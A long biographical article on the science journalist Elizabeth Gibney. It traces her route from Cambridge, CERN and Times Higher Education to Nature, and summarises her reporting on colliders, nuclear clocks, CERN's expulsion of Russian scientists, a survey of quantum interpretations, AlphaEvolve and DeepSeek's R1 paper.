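# Elizabeth Gibney: career and reporting of a senior physics and AI journalist at Nature

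## Who is Elizabeth Gibney, and what led to the job at Nature?

Elizabeth Gibney, who also goes by Lizzie, is an English science journalist and a senior reporter at *Nature*, the London-based science weekly. She joined its news team in 2013 to cover the physical sciences and now writes about physics, artificial intelligence and science policy. Before joining *Nature*, she earned a science degree and a master's in science communication, wrote for a particle-physics laboratory for two years, and then worked at three publications for people who do research, manage it or decide who funds it.

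*Nature* is both a research journal and a news magazine, with a separate staff for each. Journal editors read the manuscripts that scientists submit, send the promising ones to outside experts for peer review and decide which to publish. Reporters and their own editors produce the magazine's news, features, podcasts and videos. Rosie Mestel led this journalism group as Chief Magazine Editor before joining the nonprofit publisher Annual Reviews (Annual Reviews, 2017). *Nature* has combined research and journalism since it first appeared on 4 November 1869. By its 150th anniversary it was publishing more than 850 research papers a year and some 3,000 pieces of news, opinion and analysis. Gibney writes about research papers, including *Nature*'s own, but has no part in choosing which ones the journal publishes. Her news stories can be mistaken for research papers in searches, because both get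 the same kind of permanent identifier, and PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, lists some news stories with the reporter as author.

### Cambridge, Imperial and CERN

Gibney took a degree in natural sciences at the University of Cambridge, where students on the course study several sciences before specialising, and then an MSc in science communication at Imperial College London. Gibney's speaker biography for the 2018 ScienceWriters meeting, an annual American conference, lists both degrees.

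Imperial College London describes its master's courses in the subject as combining media training with academic perspectives. Some graduates have entered journalism much as Gibney did, including Alok Jha, who went from the MSc to the research-policy press and later worked for *The Guardian*, ITV News and *The Economist*. Jha told Imperial that the course "took apart my rigid scientific view of the world", and that journalists writing for general audiences have to look at science from the outside. This is one graduate's account, but it gives some idea of the degree's purpose.

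Gibney then spent two years as a staff writer at CERN, Europe's particle-physics laboratory near Geneva and the home of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The job was to write about CERN's work on its behalf, not to cover it as a journalist. Some accounts place Gibney on the communications team of the Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), one of the collider's two big general-purpose detectors. The two descriptions are compatible, since CMS is a large international collaboration that works at CERN and runs its own outreach. "Staff writer at CERN" is the safer wording because it comes from the conference biography, a kind of text that speakers usually supply or approve.

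Gibney next worked for two small specialist titles, *Research Fortnight* and *Research Europe*. *Research Fortnight*, which the journalist William Cullerne Bown launched in 1994, reports on research policy and funding in the UK. It sells institutional subscriptions, mainly to universities, government agencies and the research councils that award public grants. Its readers are research managers, policymakers, government scientists, individual researchers and pro-vice-chancellors for research, the senior academics who run a university's research. *Research Europe* is its sister publication for European policy and funding. People read both titles because a change in a funder's rules may decide whether their department gets money next year, and they notice when a reporter gets the rules wrong.

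### Times Higher Education, 2012–13

From 2012 to 2013, Gibney worked at *Times Higher Education*, a magazine for academics and university administrators that has a wider readership than the policy newsletters and more room for features. According to the magazine, she covered postgraduates, early-career researchers, knowledge transfer (getting university research into use in companies and public services), computing and medical research. Holly Else, who also later reported for *Nature*, took over her beat.

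In practice, Gibney's work ranged beyond that list. *Research intelligence* was Times Higher Education's weekly column on how research works and who funds it. Gibney wrote 13 of the 26 instalments published between late May and late November 2012, and a colleague, Paul Jump, wrote or co-wrote the rest. Gibney's covered unconscious gender bias in science, a European row over stem-cell funding, a scheme to repeat published experiments, and a study of a lake under the Antarctic ice. Gibney's shorter news stories were closer to the beat. In 2013, they covered a new "big data" health research centre at Oxford, the £3.4 billion in services that universities had provided to business and the community in 2011–12, and a study which found that fewer than ten graduates each from the Black Caribbean and Bangladeshi minorities went on to a research degree in an academic year.

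Times Higher Education's *Campaign launched to challenge EPSRC 'diktats'* (2012), which ends with Gibney's email address and appears on her author page, reports from a protest outside Parliament that May against the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The council, which funds much of the university research in its fields in Britain, had begun an exercise called "shaping capability" to align its spending with "national importance". Campaigners from a new group, Science for the Future, took a coffin and a horse-drawn hearse to Downing Street to mark "the death of British science". Tony Barrett, a chemist at Imperial, said of the council's chief executive, David Delpy, "If he will not change, he must go." The group wanted the council to reverse the exercise, and called for an inquiry by MPs and a review by international experts.

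Gibney also reported doubts about the campaign. The Manchester chemist Jim Thomas, who backed it, asked why so few colleagues had turned up, and suggested that some were benefiting from the council's strategy. Imran Khan, director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group for research funding, thought a fight with one research council distracted from cuts to science as a whole. The council said scientific excellence was still its first criterion. Delpy told BBC News, in *Researchers protest over 'death of British science'*, that the balance between pure and applied research had not changed.

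The protesters got part of what they wanted. In November 2012 the council's new chair, Paul Golby, dropped the rule that applicants must identify the national importance of their proposal over the next 10 to 50 years. The Royal Society of Chemistry (RSC, 2012), welcoming another *Times Higher Education* article, noted that he had also conceded that the council consulted researchers too little before key decisions. Delpy did not leave until 2014. In Jump's *No regrets, says outgoing EPSRC chief David Delpy*, he said he had enjoyed every minute of running the council.

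In the same spring Gibney covered a planned protest against a field of genetically modified wheat. Scientists at Rothamsted Research, an agricultural laboratory in Hertfordshire, had added genes that make the wheat give off a smell that repels aphids, in the hope of cutting pesticide use. A campaign group called Take the Flour Back had promised a picnic and a "mass decontamination" of the plot. Times Higher Education's *Scientists appeal to cereal killers' reason* (2012), which also ends with Gibney's email address, reports an open letter in which eight of the scientists asked the protesters to stop.

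The scientists' most interesting argument in the letter was that if activists destroyed publicly funded trials, only big corporations could afford the security to carry on such research, and the protesters said they opposed corporate control. The scientists also worried about a neighbouring experiment that had been running since 1843. Gibney noted that the trial was one of three of genetically modified crops then under way in the UK. Her story relies on the letter, though. It includes the campaigners' plans and their claim that the added genes were "most similar to a cow", but no campaigner's response to the scientists. Rothamsted's wider campaign to defend the trial, which used petitions and online media, succeeded.

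Physics was not one of Gibney's official subjects, but she occasionally wrote about it. On 4 July 2012 CERN announced that it had found a particle resembling the Higgs boson, which physicists had predicted half a century earlier as part of an explanation of why some particles have mass. Fifteen days later Gibney wrote about who would pay for the next machine in "Higgsteria: it's only the beginning", *Research Intelligence* (2012).

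The LHC smashes protons together, which works better for finding new particles than for measuring them. Since the 1960s physicists had followed proton machines with more precise ones that collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons. Two such machines were proposed to follow the LHC. The International Linear Collider had a design report due the following year, while the Compact Linear Collider, a higher-energy machine at CERN, relied on technology that was still years off. Barry Barish, the Caltech physicist leading the first project, put its cost in the same range as the LHC's, at $5 billion to $10 billion, and argued that physicists had so far made only half the investment they needed. Chris Llewellyn Smith, who had fought for the LHC's funding as head of CERN in the 1990s, said of the case for a new collider, "I've yet to see the case."

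The rest of the article discusses possible hosts. Europe already had the LHC to exploit. Barish thought the United States had not learned to take part in projects it did not control. That left Japan, and the Oxford physicist Brian Foster was willing to make "a little bet" that it would come forward within two years. Japan did not, and no one has built either machine. More than a decade later, Gibney was still writing about the LHC's successor, at *Nature*, and by then CERN was studying a different design.

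This article can't be the source of "Higgsteria", a word Gibney is sometimes credited with coining, because Michael Brooks had already used it in the *New Statesman* on the day of the announcement. His column, *The Higgs boson is science's royal wedding* (2012), also applied the word to earlier excitement in the summer of 2011. It was a hostile opinion piece, which argued that particle physics was near its end and that funding would move to other fields. Gibney asked physicists about funding and reported their disagreement.

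*Are PhD vivas still fit for purpose?* (2013), written near the end of Gibney's time at the magazine, is the best example of the postgraduate beat. It examines the oral exam that decides whether a British doctoral student gets the degree. Typically, two examiners, one from the student's university and one from outside, read the thesis separately and then question the candidate for 90 minutes to five hours. Each university runs its own exams, and Louise Morley, an education researcher at Sussex, said there was no common UK standard. Gibney described a candidate who passed with minor corrections and still left in tears, feeling "as if I had been hit on the head".

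Ron Barnett of the Institute of Education guessed that "maverick" examiners caused trouble in about 5 per cent of PhD vivas. Vernon Trafford of Anglia Ruskin University had sat through 115 vivas and counted four failures of the process, only two of them (under 2 per cent of the total) due to inappropriate examiners. Each figure reflected only one professor's experience, so Gibney went to the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales. PhD students made up 3.7 per cent of students but 6.5 per cent of the 1,605 complaints in 2011, though complaints about vivas were a very small part of a category that held only 70 cases in all.

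The article then covers possible reforms and their drawbacks. Independent chairs add to the cost of a system already strained by a 24 per cent rise in research degrees over four years. Public defences, common in continental Europe, look more open, but Trafford pointed out that the real examination has already happened on paper, so a candidate can hardly fail at the defence. Australia usually has no viva. Stan Paliwoda, recently retired from Strathclyde, wanted to keep the British version because outside examiners restrain universities that have an interest in producing as many PhDs as they can.

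### The move to Nature

That feature ran on 25 April 2013, and Gibney appears, from the available dates, to have joined *Nature* later that year as physical sciences reporter. The job centred on physics, the subject of the CERN years, but Gibney also continued to report on policy. By 2018, according to the ScienceWriters meeting, Gibney was a senior reporter covering topics from quantum physics to Brexit in print, online, audio and video. Brexit was a science story partly because British laboratories received EU research money, a core subject for *Research Europe*.

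In 2026 *Scientific American*, a sister magazine that republishes many *Nature* news stories, described Gibney as a "senior physics reporter for Nature magazine". On the social network Bluesky in 2025, Gibney used the broader description "senior reporter", covering physics, AI and policy. The broader description fits the work better, since the stories *Scientific American* has republished under Gibney's name include several on chatbots and other AI systems, among them one on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

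## What has Gibney reported on in physics and research policy, and which work won awards?

Most of Gibney's stories that Scientific American has republished are about physics. They cover particle colliders, fusion, gravitational waves and quantum experiments, and several are about clocks. She also reports on research policy, and a policy story won her a national award in 2025.

### Colliders, fusion and clocks

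Gibney has continued to report regularly on CERN, and in February 2024 covered the Future Circular Collider, the laboratory's proposed successor to the LHC. A feasibility study had worked out where and how to build it. The plan was for a tunnel about 91 kilometres around, compared with the LHC's 27, at a cost of about $17 billion. The machine would first collide electrons with positrons, as the linear colliders in Gibney's 2012 article would have done, and make enough Higgs bosons to measure them precisely. Its construction was still "far from assured", according to the summary in Scientific American.

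Later that year Gibney reported a new LHC measurement of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. In 2022 a team at Fermilab, near Chicago, had published a figure well above what the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts. That result raised hopes of physics beyond the theory. The LHC's figure agreed with the theory, which left Fermilab's as the outlier.

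A 2026 story covers measurements at CERN of "penguin" decays that don't quite match the Standard Model's predictions. In these rare events, a bottom quark turns into a strange quark through a brief loop of heavier particles, and physicists' diagrams of the process look a little like penguins. Unknown particles could also enter the loop and change how often the decay happens or the angles at which its products fly out, even if they were too heavy for the LHC to make directly. The mismatch is a hint rather than a discovery, and another recent hint, involving the W boson, has faded.

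In December 2022, after decades of attempts in the field, researchers at the US National Ignition Facility in California became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than their lasers had put into the fuel. Gibney wrote an explainer on what this "ignition" meant. The result was still a long way from a power station, because the reaction released about 3 megajoules and the lasers had drawn roughly 300 from the grid.

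Gibney has also reported on timekeeping. In November 2022 she covered an international vote to stop adding leap seconds, the occasional extra seconds that keep atomic time in step with the Earth's slightly irregular rotation. She has written about what time it is on the Moon, where satellite navigation will need its own atomic clocks, and about how melting ice has slowed the Earth's spin.

Gibney has followed nuclear clocks longer than any other subject in this area. Atomic clocks define the second by the radiation that makes an atom's electrons jump between two energy states. A nuclear clock uses a jump inside the nucleus, which is far smaller than the atom and better shielded from stray electric and magnetic fields, so in principle the clock should keep steadier time. Nearly all nuclear jumps take far more energy than a laser can supply, and the only known exception is in thorium-229. In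 September 2024 Gibney covered a breakthrough in measuring that jump precisely, and in 2026 she reported that the first nuclear clocks were ticking.

Her policy reporting in the same years was mostly about Britain and Europe. In 2024 she wrote about why the UK general election mattered for science and covered the appointment of Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, as science minister. She also reported that the number of Black professors at British universities had risen by 25 per cent in a year. In early 2025 she asked whether the war in Ukraine would push Europe into more defence research. An earlier story prompted by the war had combined her physics and policy reporting.

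### CERN's break with Russia

*CERN prepares to expel Russian scientists — but won't completely cut ties* appeared in *Nature* in September 2024, about ten weeks before the expulsion took effect. The CERN Council, which represents the member states' governments, had voted on 15 December 2023 to end cooperation with Belarus from 27 June 2024 and with Russia from 30 November 2024. CERN's agreements with such countries last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire (CERN, 2023). The Council voted less than a fortnight before the deadline for giving Belarus notice.

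CERN had been reducing its ties with Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. It suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, and in spring 2023 the experiments stopped listing Russian institutes on their papers, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

About 500 scientists stood to lose their place at CERN. *CERN to expel 500 Russian scientists from November 30*, published by Swissinfo, says that CERN's head of press, Arnaud Marsollier, confirmed the number after *Nature* reported it. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* gives the figure as "less than 500 today". Several hundred of the about 1,000 scientists from Russia who worked with CERN before the war belonged to an institute that the decision spared, so these figures don't show that half had already left.

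The rule was based on scientists' employers rather than their nationality, so a Russian physicist at a German university could keep working with CERN. Around 100 people moved to institutes outside Russia in time. Few of those affected lived in Geneva. Those who did would lose their residence permits as well as their access, according to Semafor's *CERN to expel hundreds of Russian scientists* (2024). Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, told Physics Today that the laboratory had identified a few dozen who could not or did not want to go home, some because they had signed statements against the Russian government. About 100 PhD students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

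CERN also lost 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, plus 50 million francs' worth of parts and work that Russia had promised for upgrades, according to Mnich. Swissinfo reported a lower figure, 40 million francs, for the loss to the collider's upgrade.

CERN did keep its tie with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries, and it had its own agreement with CERN, dating to 2010 (CERN Council, 2022). In June 2024 the Council chose to continue that agreement. The partners could finish existing work but start nothing new, and only scientists already involved with CERN could take part.

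Critics thought the distinction was not real. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on the LHC's ATLAS experiment, told Physics Today that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes sanctioned for acquiring, or trying to acquire, items for the Russian military. Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its staff. Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped found a group promoting science as a force for peace, thought the surviving agreement was a channel worth keeping. Sasha Glazov, who grew up in Dubna and now works in Hamburg, worried that without a route to CERN, some students might use their skills for the military instead.

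On 9 July 2025 the Association of British Science Writers (ABSW) named Gibney's article its Research Policy or Funding Story of the Year. The judges liked its combination of big science, scientists' careers and "front-page world news at its most intense", and said that Gibney "spoke to a huge number of the right people", according to *UK's leading science journalism awards* (2025), a notice from AlphaGalileo, a research-news service that sponsors the awards. They praised her legwork more than any scoop, which fits a story about a decision that CERN had made public long before.

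The judges considered 277 entries across eleven categories, and AlphaGalileo lists three other finalists in Gibney's category. Dan Clery of *Science* had written about the troubles of ITER, the giant fusion project in France, whose delays Gibney had also covered. Hannah Devlin of *The Guardian* had reported that a Chinese firm used links with British universities to seek AI for possible military use. Helen Pearson, also of *Nature*, had asked why governments make so little use of science. Winners receive a certificate, £500 and a mug.

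### What physicists think quantum mechanics means

Gibney's best-known recent piece is probably the survey that *Nature* published on 30 July 2025 for the centenary of quantum mechanics. Physicists agree on how to calculate with the theory, and its predictions have passed every test so far, but they disagree about what the calculations describe. The theory's central object is the wavefunction, a mathematical expression that gives the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Before a measurement, a particle behaves as if it were in several places at once, which is called superposition, but afterwards it is in only one. The theory does not specify how that happens, or whether anything physical happens.

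At a meeting on the German island of Heligoland to mark the centenary of quantum mechanics, Anton Zeilinger said, "There is no quantum world". Alain Aspect, who had shared a Nobel prize with him for quantum experiments, disagreed. To find out what other researchers thought, *Nature* e-mailed a survey to more than 15,000 people whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and invited those at the Heligoland meeting to take part. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* gives the full results, and Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* (2025) puts the number of respondents at 1,101.

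The respondents chose among several families of interpretation. In the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, a particle has no definite properties until someone measures it. Epistemic interpretations treat the wavefunction as a statement about knowledge or information. In the many-worlds view, every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality. In Bohmian mechanics, a "pilot" wave steers ordinary particles along definite paths. Spontaneous-collapse theories change the equations so that superpositions end on their own.

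| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Which interpretation do you favour? | Copenhagen 36%, epistemic 17%, many worlds 15%, Bohmian 7%, spontaneous collapse about 4% |
| What is the wavefunction? | A useful tool 47%, something real 36%, a description of subjective beliefs 8% |
| Is there a boundary between quantum and classical objects? | Yes 45%, no 45%, not sure 10% |
| Does an unobserved electron go through both of two slits? | The question is meaningless 48%, yes 31%, no 14% |
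| Can measuring one particle instantly affect a distant, entangled one? | Yes 39%, with the rest unsure or disagreeing |

Only 24 per cent thought their favoured interpretation was correct; the others called it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. People who chose the same interpretation often understood it differently. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 29 per cent said the wavefunction was real and 63 per cent said it was only information. Renato Renner, a theorist in Zurich, called such inconsistencies "a big surprise" and took them as a sign that many researchers use the theory without thinking much about its meaning. Respondents came closest to consensus on the value of trying to interpret the mathematics, which 86 per cent considered worthwhile.

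These percentages may not represent physicists in general. The article gives no response rate, but 1,101 replies from more than 15,000 invitations is about 7 per cent at most, and people with strong views on quantum reality had more reason to reply. Only 20 per cent of respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations favoured Copenhagen, so if such people were over-represented, true support for Copenhagen among working physicists would be higher than 36 per cent. The recruiting method also left out physicists who had not recently published on anything quantum.

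Some respondents also objected to how *Nature* had framed the questions, and more than 100 wrote in an interpretation of their own. Flaminia Giacomini, another Zurich theorist, thought that some who said yes to instant influence at a distance meant only that their information changes instantly, which would not conflict with relativity. *Nature* put the questions, method and anonymised data online, so anyone can check the breakdowns, but the data can't show how people who didn't respond would have answered.

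Despite those limits, the survey is by far the largest on the subject. A well-known poll at a conference in Austria in 2011 had 33 participants, according to Live Science's *Physicists Disagree Over Meaning of Quantum Mechanics, Poll Shows*, and one in 2016 had 149. Gibney compares the survey's 17 per cent support for epistemic views with about 7 per cent in 2016 and suggests that support may have grown. The comparison is weak, as she partly concedes, because the two surveys used different categories and methods.

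About 58 per cent of the respondents expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations, and a few mentioned efforts to put ever larger objects into superposition. In January 2026 Gibney covered the largest superposition yet. Physicists in Vienna had shown that a cluster of thousands of sodium atoms can behave as a wave as well as a particle. The result matters most for spontaneous-collapse theories, some of which predict that superpositions of big enough objects cannot last. Each larger superposition constrains those theories further. The result cannot distinguish Copenhagen from many worlds, because both predict the same outcome.

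*Scientific American* reproduced the survey with permission, according to a note under it. Gibney's other articles there also appear to be reprints, often under new headlines. *Nature* titled its Future Circular Collider story "CERN's supercollider plan: $17-billion 'Higgs factory' would dwarf LHC", while *Scientific American* ran it as "Large Hadron Collider's $17-Billion Successor Moves Forward". A count of her articles by title would therefore include some of them twice.

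### Podcasts, videos and Nature's 10

Gibney regularly appears on the weekly *Nature Podcast*, which covers subjects well beyond physics. In 2024 and early 2025 she co-presented episodes on hybrid working, fentanyl addiction, AI-designed antivenoms for snakebites, and children who can do arithmetic at a market stall but not in the classroom. Her co-presenters, including Benjamin Thompson and Nick Petrić Howe, are on *Nature*'s multimedia staff.

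The "three minute guides", short videos that each explain one idea, are closer to her own field. An early one, from February 2018, covers the "cosmic dawn", when the first stars lit up, and a faint radio signal that astronomers thought they had detected from it. A later experiment failed to find the signal. Two others, credited jointly to Gibney and *Nature* video producer Dan Fox, explain the nuclear clock and the case for a muon collider. Muons are heavier relatives of the electron. Physicists could accelerate them to very high energies in a fairly compact ring, but would have to do so before the particles decay, which takes about two millionths of a second.

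She has also contributed to Nature's 10, the magazine's yearly profiles of people who mattered in science. Journalists write the profiles as a team, and the 2018 edition names ten of them, with Gibney first.

### Earlier honours, and the 2026 awards

The Association of British Science Writers (ABSW) first recognised Gibney for a video. *Laniakea: Our home supercluster*, from September 2014, explains how astronomers redrew the boundaries of the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. They mapped how galaxies move and drew the border where the galaxies flow in different directions, much as a watershed divides two river basins. The judges of the 2015 awards highly commended it as a short film, and a BBC Four programme on parasites won the category. The ABSW's *Award Winners 1966-2023* lists it as a team entry, with Charlotte Stoddart as director and editor and "Lizzie Gibney" as reporter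 and narrator.

"Landing on a comet", a *Nature* graphic that Gibney worked on, appears to have won a 2014 medal at the Malofiej awards, an international competition for news graphics held in Spain. It covered the European Space Agency's Rosetta mission, which put a small lander on a comet in November 2014. The evidence for the medal is the portfolio of the graphic's designer, Jasiek Krzysztofiak. Some accounts say that Gibney won the medal, but the competition rewards graphics, not the reporting behind them, so it is safer not to call it a personal prize.

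There is no sign that Gibney won another award in 2026. Neither AlphaGalileo's *UK's leading science journalism awards* (2026) nor its earlier notice about the finalists mentions her, but both name only a few people and refer readers to the ABSW for the full lists. Two of the winners announced their own awards. The News Item award went to Clare Carlile and the Greenpeace unit Unearthed for an investigation into environmental harm during a drought, according to DeSmog's *‘Detailed and Determined Scoop’* (2026). Johnston (2026) reported in *Physics World’s Margaret Harris honoured for 'Feature of the Year'* that a colleague had won for an article on quirky Nobel prizes. The 2026 awards covered work from 2025, the year of the quantum survey.

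## How did AI become part of the beat, and what has Gibney reported about it?

Gibney began covering AI with stories about game-playing programs. In February 2015, less than two years after joining *Nature*, she reported on a program from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, that had taught itself to play classic Atari video games. The program was given only the pixels on the screen and the score, and across 49 games it did about as well as a professional games tester. In January 2016 she reported that another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had beaten the European champion 5–0 at the board game Go. In October 2017 she covered its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games and beat an earlier version 100–0.

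All three programs used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The Go programs could play only Go. The AI systems in Gibney's recent stories are mostly large language models (LLMs), which can write prose, code or mathematics.

By 2020 Gibney was also covering how researchers used AI and what harm it might do. That January she wrote about arguments at NeurIPS, the biggest machine-learning conference, over who should watch for bias and other social damage from the field's research. Later that year, the conference began asking authors for a statement on the wider impact of their work.

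In July 2022 Gibney asked whether machine learning could cause a reproducibility crisis in science. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had counted 329 papers across 17 fields that used the technique incorrectly. A common fault was "leakage", in which information from the test data gets into the training data, so the model appears to predict data it was in effect trained on. The worry then was that scientists were building their own models badly, whereas most now use models built by others. The contents list at IDEAS/RePEc, an index of publications, includes a September 2026 *Nature* story by Kaia Glickman whose headline gives the share of biomedical papers with signs of AI help as 90 per cent.

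### Bias, regulation and reliability

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Gibney spent much more of her time on AI. She wrote at least seven stories about it in 2024, and she had covered several of the questions in them before.

That March, Gibney reported on a study of bias in how language models respond to dialect. The researchers gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, and asked them to judge the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to sentence them to death in a hypothetical murder trial. Developers had trained some of the models to avoid openly racist statements, but this had not removed their prejudice about dialect.

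In February 2024, she explained what the European Union's AI Act would mean for research and for ChatGPT. The law exempts systems developed purely for scientific research, and its strictest requirements for general-purpose models apply to the most powerful ones.

In a July story on reliability, Gibney described an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on for several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits. The experiment was harsher than ordinary practice, since developers rarely discard their human-written text, and later work found that keeping the original data largely prevents this collapse in quality.

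Gibney also reported that year on a Google watermark for AI-written text and the use of scientific papers as training data. The three big AI stories of 2025 and 2026 all concern who can examine a model and who might misuse it.

### AlphaEvolve, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to find better algorithms. Gibney's report the same day, reprinted as Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, explains how it works. (AlphaEvolve is not a chatbot, despite that headline, though it has models of that kind inside it.)

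A user gives the system a problem, a first attempt at a solution and a way of scoring solutions. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes hundreds or thousands of changes to the attempt, and a separate program, the evaluator, scores each changed version. The best versions go back to Gemini for further changes, and the cycle repeats. Matej Balog, who co-led the work, said that over time this evolves a population of stronger algorithms. The evaluator is the most important part because a language model's suggestions are often wrong and the system needs a reliable way to reject the bad ones.

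The best-known result was in matrix multiplication, the multiplying of grids of numbers, which computers do constantly when they train neural networks. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for two four-by-four grids. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. A program can cut a large grid into blocks and apply the same method at every level, so the saving grows with the size of the grid. AlphaEvolve, a general-purpose system, outperformed AlphaTensor, which DeepMind had built earlier specifically for this kind of problem.

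Google had also used AlphaEvolve to help improve the design of its next AI chips and to find a way of assigning jobs to computers that saved 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, told Gibney that the impact had been "substantial".

Mario Krenn, who leads a group on AI for science at a Max Planck institute in Germany, was the most enthusiastic of the outside researchers Gibney spoke to. He called the paper "quite spectacular" and thought AlphaEvolve was the first successful case of general-purpose language models making new discoveries. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, expected it to help only with the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can express as code. Krenn similarly thought the method would suit problems with a concrete measure of success, giving microscopes, telescopes and materials as examples.

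The bigger disagreement was over access. Nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve, and Kohli said it needed too much computing power for DeepMind to offer it free. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" until a broader community had tested the system. Her caution applied less to the new way of multiplying matrices, which anyone can check by working through the algebra, than to the 0.7 per cent figure, which outsiders could not verify.

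Frieder wanted to wait for an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, because a company can change or withdraw its own software. Programmers released an imitation called OpenEvolve within weeks, and Google later began offering AlphaEvolve to some customers through its cloud service.

### DeepSeek's paper, September 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a language model that works through problems in steps before it answers, and let anyone download the trained parameters. Investors sold shares in Nvidia and other technology companies because of the low cost DeepSeek claimed for its models. On 17 September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on how the company had made R1, and Gibney covered it in a story that Scientific American reprinted as "Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper".

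The method was again reinforcement learning: DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers instead of having it imitate human reasoning, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek reveals secrets of low-cost AI model* explains. The model writes a batch of answers to each question, and a simple program checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the batch's average. If four of sixteen answers are right, training strongly reinforces those four, but the model learns nothing from a question when all sixteen are right.

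DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, in this way alone. It became good at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. The company added examples of clear reasoning when it trained R1, the version people downloaded, so the claim that the model learned without examples is more accurate for R1-Zero than for R1.

Most outlets picked up the cost figure. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* noted that this was the company's first estimate for R1. The estimate is the number of hours that DeepSeek's chips ran, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The company used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*.

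| What the figure covers | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek built R1 on a language model it already had. *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model*, in The Daily Star, reports that this base model had cost roughly $6 million, so the famous $300,000 figure is about a twentieth of the combined cost. Neither sum includes salaries, failed experiments or the price of the chips. *Scientific American*'s summary of Gibney's story, which says the firm made the model "for $300,000", is therefore misleading on its own. Even $6.3 million was well below the tens of millions that rival models were thought to cost, so the claim that R1 was cheap still holds.

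The paper also addressed a suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of American models. The company denied it. But DeepSeek accepted that some of the web pages used to train its base model probably contained text written by other companies' AI, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. The denial therefore covers deliberate copying but does not exclude some indirect learning from rivals' models.

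Particle.news reports that peer reviewers got DeepSeek to add material on safety and data contamination. Contamination is closely related to the leakage in Gibney's 2022 story. If a model's training data includes a test's questions, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. That mattered for this paper because it reported that R1-Zero scored 86.7 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer.

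AI companies rarely submit their models to peer review. One of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he also thought it too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the company's models. Reviewers can demand details and question the tests, but they do not repeat a training run on 512 chips, and DeepSeek has not released its training data.

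### Can Nature's reporters cover Nature's papers?

The DeepSeek story put Gibney in an awkward position because her employer had published the paper she was reporting on. *Nature* had already published the papers she covered on Atari, Go, the jackrabbits and Google's watermark. Her colleagues also routinely report on research published in the journal. The IDEAS/RePEc contents list for one September 2026 issue includes both a news story by Mohana Basu on tutoring children by phone and the research paper behind it.

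The objection is that *Nature* gains when people think its papers are important, and its news pages help decide which ones people hear about. This can matter even if nobody tells a reporter what to cover, because a paper in the reporter's own journal is easy to notice and hard to call dull. *Nature* had a further interest in the DeepSeek paper because it wanted other AI companies to submit their models for peer review. On the day the paper came out, it published an editorial urging them to do so, and a news story that described the paper as a landmark supported the same campaign. Other outlets then relied on the story. The Daily Star, for example, took its figure of more than 10 million downloads from it.

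*Nature*'s stated policy is that its news team is editorially independent of the journal, and its reporters often say so when they write about the journal or its publisher. How the team covers *Nature* papers that go wrong is better evidence of independence than the policy itself. In 2024 it published a long investigation by Dan Garisto into Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester whose two *Nature* papers claiming room-temperature superconductivity had both been retracted. Garisto examined how the journal had handled the papers as well as what Dias had done, which would be hard to explain if the journal's editors controlled the news.

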